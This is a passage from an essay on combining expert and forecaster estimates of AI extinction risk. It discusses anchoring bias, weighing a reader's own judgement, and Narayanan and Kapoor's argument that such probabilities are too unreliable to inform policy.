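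Knowing about the bias may not be enough to resist it either. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure 50% too high or too low. Warning them that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down made no significant difference. A reader should therefore write down their own estimate of AI risk before looking up anyone else's.

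### Judging the arguments instead

One objection to weighing opinions is that an argument is equally good whoever makes it, so readers should judge the arguments and ignore the speakers. This is right for arguments that a reader can check completely. If a mathematician with shares in an AI company publishes a proof, the shares don't matter once someone has verified every step.

Few arguments about AI risk are like that. Many depend on testimony, such as a company's account of what its unreleased models did in its own tests. The speaker also chooses which evidence to mention, and a reader who checks only that evidence won't learn what was left out.

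The model can include the reader's own judgement as one more estimate with its own error. If a reader has studied the arguments and arrived at 20%, with a typical error of 1.5 in log odds, adding that estimate would raise the combined result from 4.1% to 5.6%. With a typical error of only 0.5, the result would be 12%. The objection therefore depends on how accurately readers judge these arguments for themselves. Someone with no training in the relevant fields has little reason to claim an error of 0.5, because safety leaders and superforecasters have studied the question and still differ by far more than that.

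### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more serious objection in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They say a forecaster could justify a probability by the frequency of similar past events, by a well-tested theory, or by personal judgement. Insurers can use frequencies for car accidents, and astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid. There are no similar events and no such theory for extinction by AI, so forecasters have only personal judgement. They argue that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't validate that judgement, because it can't show whether a forecaster overestimates very rare events. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of possible risks.

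Narayanan and Kapoor have a stake in calling AI overhyped, but that doesn't refute their argument, much of which is correct. None of the doubts about bias in the worked example comes from a test on comparable events. A reader who accepts their argument in full should enter it into the model as a larger doubt. With a doubt of 3 for every group, meaning each group's odds could easily be wrong by a factor of 20, the result is 3.4% with a range of 0.1% to 51%. That range is almost useless, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

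The dispute is then whether a doubt of 1 to 1.5 or one of 3 is closer to the truth. Some evidence favours the smaller figures, at least for the researchers, whose answers are not arbitrary. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. But people can give consistent answers and still share the same error, and the gap between safety leaders and superforecasters shows that at least one well-informed group has made a large error. The range of 1% to 15% is therefore more likely to be too narrow than too wide.

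A government can follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on policy and still use the estimates. If it wants its policies to work across a range of risks, it has to decide how wide that range is, and the opinions of people who have studied the question are among the few things it can use. But it should not base a policy on the difference between 4% and 6%.
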